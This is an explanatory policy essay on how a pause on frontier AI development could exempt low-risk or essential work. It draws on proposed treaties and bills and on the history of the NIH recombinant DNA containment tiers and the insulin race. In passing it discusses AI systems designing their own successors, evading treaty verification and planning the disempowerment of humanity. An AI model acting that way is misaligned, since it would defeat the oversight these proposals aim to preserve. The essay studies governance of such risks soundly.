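# Exemptions for low-risk AI during a pause on frontier development

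## What a pause on frontier AI would stop, and why it would need exemptions

A frontier pause is a binding or voluntary halt to training AI systems more capable than existing ones, or than a stated limit allows. Its supporters mostly want it to last until researchers know how to keep more powerful systems under control. Few of them want to stop all AI work, and they aren't worried about a hospital training a model to spot tumors or an office using last year's chatbot. A pause therefore needs exemptions, or carve-outs, which let defined kinds of work continue while it lasts. Because the permitted work runs on the same chips as the forbidden work and uses largely the same methods, a badly drafted exemption would let developers continue forbidden work by presenting it as permitted.

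### The kinds of work involved

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and training sets them. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next word in a passage of text, and a program compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the weights to make the right word more likely. After trillions of these steps, the model is a general-purpose system that can do many unrelated tasks, including ones its makers never planned for. A narrow system can do only one task or a small family of them.

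Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. The total shows roughly how much hardware and money went into the run. A computing limit forbids training runs above a set number of FLOP or requires approval for them.

Pretraining is only one way to get a more capable model. Post-training trains an existing model further, for instance by rewarding it for solving problems with checkable answers. It usually costs less than pretraining, and it gives current models much of their skill at programming and long reasoning. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of a more capable one, which passes on ability at low cost.

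Inference means running a finished model, whether to answer a customer's question or to write code for the model's own successor. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Anyone with a copy of such an open-weight model can run it or post-train it without the developer's knowledge, and the developer cannot get the copies back.

### What recent proposals would halt

The most detailed recent plan for a pause is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition against superintelligence, which it defines as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty's main rule would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval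 and monitoring for runs between that and a lower limit. Smaller runs would need neither, and people could keep using existing models.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave small-scale training unrestricted. But researchers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computation, so a run that is harmless when the treaty is signed might not be harmless some years later. The draft would therefore restrict research into better training algorithms, including some small-scale research. It would also restrict research that could defeat the treaty's methods of verification.

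Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, set out four options for American regulation in *How to pace the US frontier*, which they call tentative and worked out in under a week. The first, which they treat as a stopgap, is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies keep for internal use. One way to enforce it would be to make companies use all their computing power for external inference, that is, serving outside customers. If internal use were also allowed, a company could have its models design the next generation without breaking the rule. Taken literally, the rule would also stop a frontier company from training even a small diagnostic model.

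The second option from Lifland and colleagues lets some training resume. A company would have to devote, for example, at least 70 percent of its computing to outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for everything else. An exemption for safety work would normally require auditors to decide whether a project makes models safer or merely more capable. Here, auditors would check only that the company publishes the code and outputs from the safety share, with limited exceptions, on the theory that few companies will give away work that advances their own products.

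The third option would restrict which models may help with AI research, perhaps to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Under the fourth, outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company's activities, and the government would cap that risk, for example at a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company with a strong case that its next model was safe could then proceed, so the assessment would provide the exemption without a list of permitted work.

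The farthest-reaching proposal in Congress comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause, according to the sponsors' official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The ban would cover systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, and systems that "can easily be modified" to do so. It would also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The pause would cover "advanced AI development" and last until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place.

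The ban's first definition works something like an exemption, because it covers only systems that perform across a broad range of tasks. It leaves out a program that far outperforms people at predicting the shapes of proteins but can do nothing else. The wording about easy modification widens the ban to include a model that falls short today but would meet the definition after a little post-training. The pause has no comparable limit. The summary lists no exemptions from it and does not define "advanced," so a developer of medical software might not be able to tell whether the pause applies to its work. Yet the penalties for violating or circumventing the pause run to 20 years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty" for companies.

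Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants to slow frontier development without pausing it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, stated that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." It proposed outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination between governments worldwide. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable," on the grounds that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that AI's benefits are great, and that it can be built safely.

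The closest thing to a prohibition in the second essay is a restriction on how AI is used. In a passage quoted at length in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which companies could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. The waiting period would not cover selling the model or using it in a hospital. But Amodei also points out that using AI to build AI is a broad spectrum, from mundane jobs such as writing data-filtering code to models that build their successors unaided. Someone would have to decide where on that spectrum the restriction starts.

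Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks it is too short. By the AI Futures Project's modeling, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. Anthropic has also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks while its other research continues, and the same modeling estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Both estimates carry wide uncertainty, but the gap between six weeks and three days suggests how much progress can continue when a pause covers only pretraining. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then negotiate with China.

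### The debate in December 2026

Much of the pressure for limits has come from inside the industry. In July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They asked for the option to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so yet, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026).

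White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September essay. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called it fearmongering and said China had no plans to slow down.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common ceilings that no developer would cross until the ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone. The ceilings would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. This proposal comes closer to a frontier pause than anything in Amodei's essays, and it would not restrict work below the ceiling. Pachocki did not say where the first ceiling should sit or when it should take effect, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *OpenAI主动提议给AI发展“限速”，警告2027年AI或开始自我加速* (2026).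 A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote, "We need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people." In the same announcement, he called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

The White House has resisted. President Trump wants to leave AI "exactly where it is," which *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts with the more cautious line of China's leader, Xi Jinping. On September 29 Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."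 The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections makes a fight between Congress and the president over AI rules more likely.

The resistance reflects a suspicion of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules that govern it to its own advantage. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn this accusation before. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers and was the White House's AI czar until March, made a version of it in September. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the companies they were free to slow down on their own and should stop pretending the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel." Sacks also opposed an approval process that would supersede product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products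 cause.

Exemptions could weaken this charge or strengthen it. A limit that exempts small training runs would spare most of the start-ups that a cartel would want to shut out. But the largest companies have the most lawyers and technical staff to lend to whoever drafts the rules, and an exemption written to fit one company's product would clearly be regulatory capture.

### The case for exemptions and the case against

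The clearest argument for exemptions is that a pause would block beneficial uses of AI. Scher and colleagues list forgone benefits first among the downsides of the treaty they propose. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. It is less clear how much of this benefit an exemption could preserve. If the cures depend on general-purpose systems well beyond today's, exempting small, specialized medical models would preserve only part of it.

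Exemptions can also make a pause easier to pass. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist yet, and they propose offering reluctant countries access to AI infrastructure for allowed uses as one inducement. That offer is valuable only if the list of allowed uses is good. At home, a pause that took away tools people already rely on would turn those people against it, including many who have no view on superintelligence.

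Exemptions can also make governments that sign a pause more likely to comply. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that members are more likely to violate a treaty that leaves them too little control over their own affairs, especially where nobody can force them to obey. Finke is writing about how such a treaty should end, and the remedy discussed is a way out of it. Exemptions can help for a similar reason, since a government that can get permission for the one project it badly wants has less reason to run it in secret.

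One argument against exemptions is that companies would have an incentive to exploit them. Finke expects companies to put substantial effort into meeting whatever condition would relax a treaty, "irrespective of the intent behind it." They could start trying to meet the conditions for an exemption on the first day of a pause. A developer might call a general-purpose system a medical one because doctors use it, or split a large project into pieces that each look small. It might also put its money into post-training and distillation instead of pretraining.

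Exemptions also widen over time. Finke points out that even a computing limit below what developers commonly use would not stop AI development, because data and algorithms would keep improving. An exemption for small runs would then cover increasingly strong models with no change to its wording. Exempting inference carries a similar risk now that models do a growing share of AI research.

Someone also has to define the work each exemption covers, judge doubtful cases and check that projects remain what their owners said they were. Wrongly exempting a dangerous model can be harder to correct than wrongly refusing a harmless project. A regulator can reverse a refusal a month later, though patients may have suffered from the delay, but cannot recall a model once its weights have been published.

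These are strong reasons to keep exemptions few and review them often, but they don't justify having none, partly because a total ban would be harder to police than a partial one. Scher and colleagues think their treaty could be verified because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which inspectors can find and monitor. A small model can be trained on a handful of chips or an ordinary computer, so a government that banned such training would have to search universities and private homes for work that endangers nobody. That would take inspectors away from the large data centers.

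### Two grounds for an exemption

A project can deserve an exemption because it is low-hazard or because it is essential, and arguments about a pause often confuse the two. A low-hazard exemption covers work that the authorities judge unlikely to cause serious harm. The tumor-spotting model qualifies if it is small and can do little besides read scans. Its usefulness is irrelevant, so an equally limited model that sorts holiday photographs would also qualify. An essential-use exemption covers work that is still hazardous but that society needs and has no acceptable substitute for. Suppose that attackers were using AI to break into hospital networks, and that only a model above the computing limit could find the weaknesses first. That model would not be low-hazard, since it would be at least as good at breaking in. The argument for training it would be that the hospitals need protection and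 there is no other way to provide it.

Exemptions based on low hazard require different evidence from exemptions based on need. Engineers can test for hazard, at least roughly, and can write the result into a general rule that applies to everyone without an application. Need depends on circumstances, so somebody has to weigh it case by case, set conditions, and withdraw permission once a substitute appears. If the two are confused, an applicant could show that a project is valuable and receive the lighter rules meant for safe projects. For example, a medical project might be exempted for its value even though a powerful general-purpose system is as hazardous in medical use as in any other.

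The model for low-hazard exemptions is the US system for regulating recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genes from one organism into another. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of biomedical research, sorted these experiments into containment tiers by estimated hazard, each with fixed safety conditions. It later exempted the least hazardous experiments from its rules entirely.

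The model for essential-use exemptions is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members let production of some banned chemicals continue for uses such as asthma inhalers, where patients' health depended on them and no acceptable substitute was yet available. Finke also counts the protocol among the agreements comparable to one on AI.

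## Sorting work by hazard: the recombinant DNA containment tiers

Scientists usually make recombinant DNA using bacteria, which carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, apart from their main chromosome. A scientist takes out a plasmid, cuts it open with an enzyme and mixes it with DNA from another species that the same enzyme has cut into pieces. Some of the loops close again with a foreign piece inside. The scientist then puts such a loop into a living bacterium, the host, which copies the foreign gene along with its own every time it divides. The plasmid is the vector, which carries the gene into the host, and a virus can do the same job. The product is still almost entirely bacterial, as Talbot points out in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983), because the foreign DNA usually makes up less than a thousandth of the total.

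Biologists wanted to use the technique to copy single genes in bulk for study, and they hoped bacteria would one day make scarce medicines. They also worried that a foreign gene might turn a harmless gut bacterium into a dangerous one, which could escape and multiply.

### The moratorium of 1974

The controversy grew out of an experiment that the biochemist Paul Berg was preparing at Stanford University in 1971. He wanted to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, to bacterial genes carried by a virus that infects bacteria. He also planned to put the hybrid into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but postponed that part after another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). By 1973 a new enzyme had made splicing DNA much easier. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy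 of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the academy turned to Berg.

In July 1974 Berg's committee published a letter asking scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. One type would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that their strain did not already have. The other would join DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses. For ordinary animal DNA, the committee asked only that scientists "carefully weigh" an experiment before doing it.

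All other work could continue without anyone's permission, including splicing plant genes or moving a gene for a harmless trait from one bacterium to another. A pause written this way needs no exemptions, because it stops only the work it names. The Sanders and Casar bill instead imposes a broad pause and lists no exemptions. Berg's committee could keep its list short partly because the moratorium was a stopgap. The letter also called for an international meeting early the next year, and for an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to write proper rules.

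### From Asilomar to the NIH guidelines

In February 1975, about 150 scientists met for three and a half days at the Asilomar conference center in California to discuss what should replace the moratorium. Working groups proposed classes of experiment and safety conditions for each. Some participants thought the proposals excessive. James Watson, who had sat on Berg's committee, called for an end to the moratorium without the restrictions one group wanted, and Maxine Singer of NIH asked what had changed in six months. On the last morning, a large majority agreed that most work should resume with safeguards and that some experiments should still wait. Fredrickson reports four or five votes against the final statement.

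NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met for the first time the next day. It adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules and spent most of the following year writing its own. In December 1975 the members met and compared three drafts line by line, voting on each item. Most people who wrote in to criticize an earlier draft thought it too lax, according to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976). NIH director Donald Fredrickson issued the final guidelines on June 23, 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar rules and applied to research NIH funded. Other federal agencies soon adopted them, but private companies had no legal duty to follow them.

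The scientist in charge of a project worked out which safety conditions it needed. A committee at the scientist's university, now called an institutional biosafety committee, checked the laboratory and the training of its staff and certified both to NIH every year. The NIH reviewers who judged the grant application then assessed the hazard independently. A scientist who thought the guidelines too mild for a particular experiment had a duty to raise the containment level, but lowering it required approval from both the university and NIH.

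### Physical and biological containment

The guidelines combined two kinds of barrier. The first, physical containment, kept organisms inside the laboratory and had four levels, P1 to P4. P1 required the same care as a hospital laboratory that grows bacteria from patients. P2 added limits on who could enter, a ban on drawing up liquids by mouth, and safety cabinets for some operations. In a P3 laboratory, air flowed inward to keep germs from drifting into the corridor. P4, for the most dangerous organisms, required airlocks, showers, changes of clothing and the decontamination of all air and waste, and scientists worked through gloves built into airtight cabinets. Only a few P4 laboratories existed in the United States, according to the *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. The advisory committee stopped at four levels partly because nobody could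 estimate the hazards precisely enough to justify more.

Biological containment relies on a host and vector that survive poorly outside the laboratory. The idea became prominent at Asilomar, where the molecular biologist Sydney Brenner pressed for it. Most of the work used E. coli K-12, a strain that laboratories had grown since the 1920s and that does not usually settle in the human gut. EK1 meant K-12 with approved vectors. For EK2, scientists had to cripple the system further, for instance by making the bacterium sensitive to sunlight and bile, or dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature. They then had to show that no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the foreign DNA under conditions like those outside the laboratory. EK3 was for crippled systems that had passed further confirming tests, but the committee had not yet decided what those tests should be, and no EK3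 system existed.

Each kind of experiment required a pair of levels, which depended mainly on where the foreign DNA came from. The pairs below are for "shotgun" experiments, in which scientists insert pieces of an organism's whole DNA without knowing which genes the pieces contain.

| Source of the DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Primates, including humans | P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2 |
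| Other mammals and birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2; P3 with EK2 if the species makes a potent toxin |
| Plants, insects, yeasts | P2 with EK1; P3 with EK2 if the species makes a dangerous product or carries disease |
| Bacteria that do not swap genes with E. coli in nature | P2 with EK2, or P3 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that do swap genes with E. coli | P1 with EK1 |

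An individual project could also qualify for a lower level. If a scientist had purified the DNA to 99 percent and knew it was free of harmful genes, the project could generally drop one step on either scale. If the scientist had copied a single piece of DNA, analyzed it thoroughly and convinced NIH that it was harmless, the requirement fell to EK1 with P1 or P2.

These rules would have required very different levels of containment for three early experiments. In one, scientists put fragments of yeast DNA into E. coli that could not make histidine, which every cell needs to grow. Some of the bacteria then grew without added histidine, the first sign that a gene from a more complex organism might work inside a bacterium. Yeast DNA needed only P2 with EK1, so an ordinary K-12 strain in a modestly equipped laboratory would have been enough.

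By 1974 another group had put toad DNA into E. coli. A shotgun experiment with toad DNA would have required P2 and EK2, and the scientists would have had to wait for a crippled host because the committee didn't approve the first one until April 1976. But this group was working with one known set of genes, so it could have used EK1 if it had purified them to NIH's standard.

The containment rules forbade Berg's SV40 experiment as he had planned it in 1971. DNA from an animal virus required either a P4 laboratory and an EK2 host or a P3 laboratory and an EK3 host, so nobody could put it into ordinary E. coli, even in the most secure laboratory. Berg could have gone ahead in a P4 laboratory with a weakened EK2 host.

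The guidelines also banned some work regardless of containment. Scientists could not use DNA from the most dangerous disease organisms, insert genes for potent toxins such as snake venom, or release any recombinant organism into the environment. They could not grow more than ten liters of an organism known to make a harmful product unless the advisory committee expressly agreed. They also could not give a microbe drug resistance that it did not acquire naturally if this might stop the drug from working against disease. This last ban did not cover E. coli, which already acquires resistance to every antibiotic known to work against it.

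### Setting the levels without data on harm

No one had seen recombinant DNA harm anyone when the committee chose these levels. Its members wrote that the hazards could be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon" but not known, so they relied on guesses, speculation and votes. For example, they voted eight to four to require a step less containment for DNA from the embryos of cold-blooded vertebrates than for DNA from adults.

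The committee guessed at the hazard of DNA from each source by starting with its similarity to human DNA. It presumed that any protein a bacterium did make from an animal gene would do the most harm if it resembled one already active in people. NIH gives the example of a bacterium that makes insulin, which would be useful in a laboratory and possibly dangerous outside it. Tissue from animals closely related to humans was also more likely to contain viruses that infect humans. Embryos carry fewer viruses than adults, so DNA from primate embryos needed less containment than DNA from adult primates. DNA from bacteria that exchange genes with E. coli in nature needed the least, on the theory that those combinations had already occurred.

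The argument about protein soon weakened, because researchers using recombinant DNA found that the genes of complex organisms contain long interruptions, called introns. Bacteria cannot remove introns, so they can seldom make a working protein from a raw piece of human DNA, but they often can from another bacterium's gene. Judged by protein production alone, the committee's scale was closer to the reverse of the correct order than to the correct one. The argument about viruses did not depend on introns.

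There were at least some measurements of the host's survival. Volunteers and calves had swallowed large doses of K-12, and the bacteria had mostly passed through without multiplying. But the committee was wary of generalizing from this, since the result depends on what else lives in the gut. Antibiotics might kill the bacteria that compete with K-12, so under the draft guidelines people taking them were to stay away from the work until a week after their treatment.

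The committee's policy was to start each class of experiment at its highest containment level and lower the level only when the assessed risk changed. Much of the case for this rested on the fear of an irreversible mistake. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer argued that an escaped organism would keep reproducing, whereas people can stop making a pesticide such as DDT. The ethicist Daniel Callahan thought that scientists had no moral obligation to do this research but did have an obligation to do no harm, so the benefit of the doubt should go to the "worriers."

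Because the containment requirements started high, experiments that needed EK3 were in effect still under a moratorium, as NIH admitted. The restrictions also made it harder to find out whether they were necessary. Fredrickson wrote in a later memoir that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks." Philip Handler, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, had suggested deliberately doing the most worrying experiments in P4 laboratories and revising the rules based on the results. NIH accepted a responsibility to support such research.

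### How the tiers came down

In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 is harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA cannot make it cause disease. NIH took another 18 months to change its rules. It published one set of proposals in September 1977 and another in July 1978. It mailed the second set to more than 2,500 people, received 170 responses and held a public hearing.

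The revised guidelines of December 22, 1978 lowered the required containment for most experiments. For the first time, they also fully exempted the classes of experiment with the lowest estimated hazard. At the same time, NIH brought more outsiders into the decisions. The advisory committee had grown from 14 scientists to 25 voting members, at least six of them with knowledge of law, public attitudes, the environment, public health or similar fields. Every local committee had to include at least two people from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community.

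Talbot thinks the most important change may have been a procedure for making further changes. Anyone could propose an amendment. NIH published it at least 30 days before a regular meeting of the advisory committee, which considered public comments, debated the proposal in open session and voted. A named official then made the decision and published the reasons. NIH amended the guidelines in this way about every three months until August 1982. By then many more classes of experiments were exempt, and the rest generally needed less containment and fewer advance approvals.

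The 1976 guidelines promised annual reviews but set out no clear process for revision. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the advisory committee, argues in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the lack of a process may have been a bigger problem than the strictness of the rules, because any proposal to change them could look like an attempt to break them. He estimates that Asilomar and the committee together delayed the research by two or three years at most.

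### Did the loosening follow evidence or pressure?

The order of events supports the view that evidence led NIH to relax its rules, since the Falmouth experts reached their conclusion before NIH relaxed any of them. NIH also relaxed selectively, keeping its controls on toxin genes and dangerous disease organisms. Other industrialized countries seem to have loosened their rules at about the same time. Laboratory experience also supported the looser rules. By 1983, according to Talbot, scientists had made millions of recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories over more than ten years, and nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard.

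A skeptic could argue that new evidence was not the only reason the rules were loosened. NIH funded the research it regulated, and many of its advisers worked in the field. Two British scientists had already presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 was unlikely to pass its plasmids to other gut bacteria, so the experts at Falmouth were partly accepting evidence that was already two years old. NIH published its plan for a program to assess the risks only in April 1979, four months after the first exemptions. By that year Singer, one of the earliest to urge caution, was complaining that the rules were not loosening fast enough. In 1980 and 1981 some of the organizers of Asilomar wanted to abolish the advisory committee and make what remained of the guidelines voluntary. Companies racing to produce insulin also had their own reasons to want lighter rules.

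There was also political pressure in the other direction. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and Walters suspects that the threat of a new regulatory agency, along with an activist cabinet secretary, slowed the revision. For K-12, then, the levels seem to have fallen because of the evidence, while politics had more influence on the timing. The later amendments are harder to judge. A clean record under containment doesn't prove that the same work is safe without it, though the record is stronger evidence if it stays clean as containment is reduced.

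### What is exempt today

The guidelines are still in force. According to NIH's *4.1.27 Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, they cover all recombinant DNA research at any institution that receives NIH support for such work, whoever funds the particular project. Much routine work is now exempt. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines*, updated in 2026, lists among the exemptions most gene copying in E. coli K-12, baker's yeast and the soil bacterium Bacillus subtilis. The exemptions also cover putting a gene back into the species it came from, combining DNA from species that exchange it naturally, and growing less than half of an animal virus's genome in cultured cells. The university still requires its scientists to register exempt experiments with the local committee, which gives the committee a chance to catch misclassified projects.

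Work with an approved host can still fall under the rules, depending on what a scientist puts into the host and how much of it the scientist grows. In a version archived in 2009, NIH's *Appendix C. Exemptions Under Section III-F-6* exempts most work with *E. coli* K-12, but not experiments that use DNA from dangerous disease organisms, copy genes for toxins, or involve large volumes, for example more than ten liters of culture.

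NIH can also tighten the guidelines when a new hazard appears. In August 2023 it proposed minimum containment requirements for organisms with gene drives, which are engineered to spread a chosen gene through a wild population (NIH, 2024).

In 2025 NIH introduced requirements to make the local committees' work more open to the public. That September it began overhauling its biosafety policy, and on August 19, 2026 it published a draft that would replace the guidelines, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. It took comments until October 19. The draft would cover biological hazards in general, whether or not they involve recombinant DNA, and would match oversight to the risk. According to CITI Program (2026), a research training provider, it would also give the local committees more responsibilities and create a center to analyze data on accidents.

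After 50 years, NIH wants to regulate by hazard instead of by technique. David Baltimore, an organizer of Asilomar, had urged something similar while the first guidelines were still a draft. He wanted the rules to concentrate on DNA that might be dangerous, not on joining DNA itself.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Regulators designing a pause on frontier AI would face the same choice between regulating a technique and regulating a hazard. A computing limit depends on how developers make a model, not on what the model can do. It is attractive because officials can apply it before training starts, just as NIH could check the source of DNA before an experiment. But the source of the DNA was a poor guide to danger, and NIH learned this only because research continued at a reduced pace. If a pause stopped all work above a limit, regulators would have fewer chances to learn that they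 had set the limit in the wrong place.

AI also has no good counterpart to the crippled bacterium. Scientists could measure, before an experiment, how likely an EK2 host was to survive outside the laboratory, and a bacterium that needs a rare nutrient will die even if it escapes. A stolen copy of a model's weights runs as well as the original, and post-training may bring out abilities that testers never saw. So containment for AI has to depend much more on guarding the place where the model is kept. Peter Barton Hutt, a lawyer who commented on the draft guidelines, thought this kind of barrier was too exposed to human error to rely on wherever there was a real risk.

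The K-12 exemption also benefited from thousands of laboratories using the same strain for years, so what scientists learned about it in 1975 was still true in 1978. AI developers replace their models within months, and a good safety record for one model is weaker evidence about the next. An exemption closely based on the one for K-12 would therefore name particular models with long records, and would lapse if a developer trained certain abilities into them. Exempting every model below a certain size would follow the K-12 example much less closely, because it would cover models that nobody has tested yet.

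The largest difference may be that the feared harm from recombinant DNA never appeared. NIH's experience shows how a regulator can relax precautions in an orderly way when they prove stricter than necessary. It is little evidence of how well the tiers would have worked if one of the early guesses about danger had been right. The amendment procedure was built for gradual change, with at least 30 days' notice before a committee meeting and a decision some time after that. This was fast enough for lowering containment, where waiting only delayed an experiment. A regulator who learned that an exempt class of AI models was dangerous would need a way to suspend the exemption the same day.

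## How the recombinant DNA rules were avoided, broken and enforced

Diabetics in the 1970s injected insulin from animals, which often caused allergic reactions. A bacterium carrying a human insulin gene could, in principle, make the human hormone cheaply and in any quantity. By the summer of 1976, when NIH issued its guidelines, American scientists were already planning to create one, and three groups soon led the field. One used a method that the guidelines did not cover. The other two eventually took their work to Europe, but scientists in one of them had already broken the rules in California.

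### The race for human insulin

Two of the groups, one led by Walter Gilbert at Harvard and the other by William Rutter and Howard Goodman at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), wanted to copy the natural gene. Cells that produce insulin copy the gene into messenger RNA and cut out the introns. The scientists planned to purify this RNA and use an enzyme to copy it back into DNA, which a bacterium could read because the introns were gone. Stern (1995) explains in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* that this method also promised to teach them how cells control their genes.

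The third group worked for Genentech, which the UCSF biochemist Herbert Boyer and the venture capitalist Robert Swanson founded in 1976. Genentech paid Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, of the City of Hope medical center near Los Angeles, to build the insulin gene from scratch. Chemists knew the order of the amino acids in insulin, so they could work out a DNA sequence that would code for it and assemble that sequence from chemical units they bought. An earlier artificial gene had taken 24 postdoctoral researchers nine years, but Itakura cut the time to weeks. The team practiced on somatostatin, a simpler human hormone, and had bacteria making it by August 1977.

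Under the 1976 guidelines, work with DNA copied from human tissue in practice required a P4 laboratory. According to Stern, the guidelines did not cover cloning with synthetic DNA, so Genentech's scientists needed to take only minimal precautions. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces this difference in treatment to a fear of putting unknown fragments of animal and virus genes into live bacteria. A synthetic gene contains no unknown fragments because its makers choose the whole sequence.

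The difference mattered less while the groups worked with rat genes, which did not need a P4 laboratory. By the summer of 1978 Gilbert's group had bacteria making rat insulin, and the race moved on to the human gene. Most laboratories secure enough for natural human DNA were military ones, built for biological weapons research. Gilbert used connections at Biogen, a new company that was funding the work, to get a month at Porton Down in England. The drug company Eli Lilly, which was funding the UCSF group, arranged for the postdoctoral researcher Axel Ullrich to work at its site in France, where the containment rules were slightly looser. Genentech's scientists worked in a leased warehouse in South San Francisco.

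Genentech announced on September 6, 1978 that it had cloned the human insulin gene in E. coli, according to *How to produce 'marketable and profitable results for the company'*. Ullrich's attempt in France failed, partly because his materials became contaminated on the journey. By Yi's account, Gilbert's group got no further than rat genes at Porton Down. Eli Lilly signed a contract with Genentech.

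Only Ullrich's trip looks like an evasion of the rules. Gilbert went abroad to find the strict containment that the American guidelines required, whereas Ullrich went to a place with looser requirements. A pause on frontier AI in a single country would encourage more moves like Ullrich's, and they would be easier to make, since a company can rent computing power in another country without sending anyone there.

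The exemption from the guidelines clearly helped Genentech, but the company might have won the race without it. Riggs later recalled that the controversy over recombinant DNA "actually influenced a change in the plan," and Yi argues that the outcome might have been different without Asilomar. Stern puts more weight on the groups' different aims. University scientists were trying to train students and answer general questions about genes, few of which a synthetic gene could answer. Genentech needed a product to avoid bankruptcy. Stern also thinks that Ullrich would have finished behind Genentech even if all had gone well in France.

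### A line drawn by the origin of the DNA

The rules required far stricter containment for raw human DNA than for synthetic genes. The advisory committee's fear of hidden viruses justified this difference, because no virus can hide in a sequence that chemists have assembled unit by unit. Its fear of active proteins didn't justify it, because bacteria can seldom make a working protein from raw human DNA, while Genentech's synthetic gene was designed for bacteria to read. Genentech was trying to create a bacterium that makes insulin, which was NIH's own example of a possibly dangerous organism.

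Genentech's method did include a safeguard, since neither of the two E. coli strains it used made working insulin by itself. Each strain made one of the insulin molecule's two chains, attached to a bacterial protein, according to *Strategies to Enhance Periplasmic Recombinant Protein Production Yields in Escherichia coli*. The manufacturer separated the chains from the bacterial protein and purified them before joining them. But by Stern's account of the rules, the exemption would also have applied to a single strain that made the whole hormone. NIH's guidelines now cover synthetic as well as recombinant DNA.

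A frontier pause would have the same weakness if it defined forbidden work by how developers make a model, for instance by counting only pretraining computation. Funding would also shift toward methods the rule left out. NIH had turned down Riggs and Itakura's request to fund the somatostatin project. Genentech, which had a commercial reason to want genes that the guidelines did not cover, paid for it instead, and gene synthesis became a practical technique within about a year.

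### The uncertified plasmid at UCSF

*Do Research Moratoria Work?*, by Cook-Deegan, describes how UCSF scientists broke the rules at home before they took their work abroad. Before anyone could use a new plasmid, the advisory committee had to approve it and the director of NIH then had to certify it. At the start of 1977, NIH had certified only two plasmids for work with mammalian DNA. Scientists in Boyer's university laboratory had designed a better one, pBR322. The committee provisionally approved it when it met on January 15 to 17, but wanted more data before certification.

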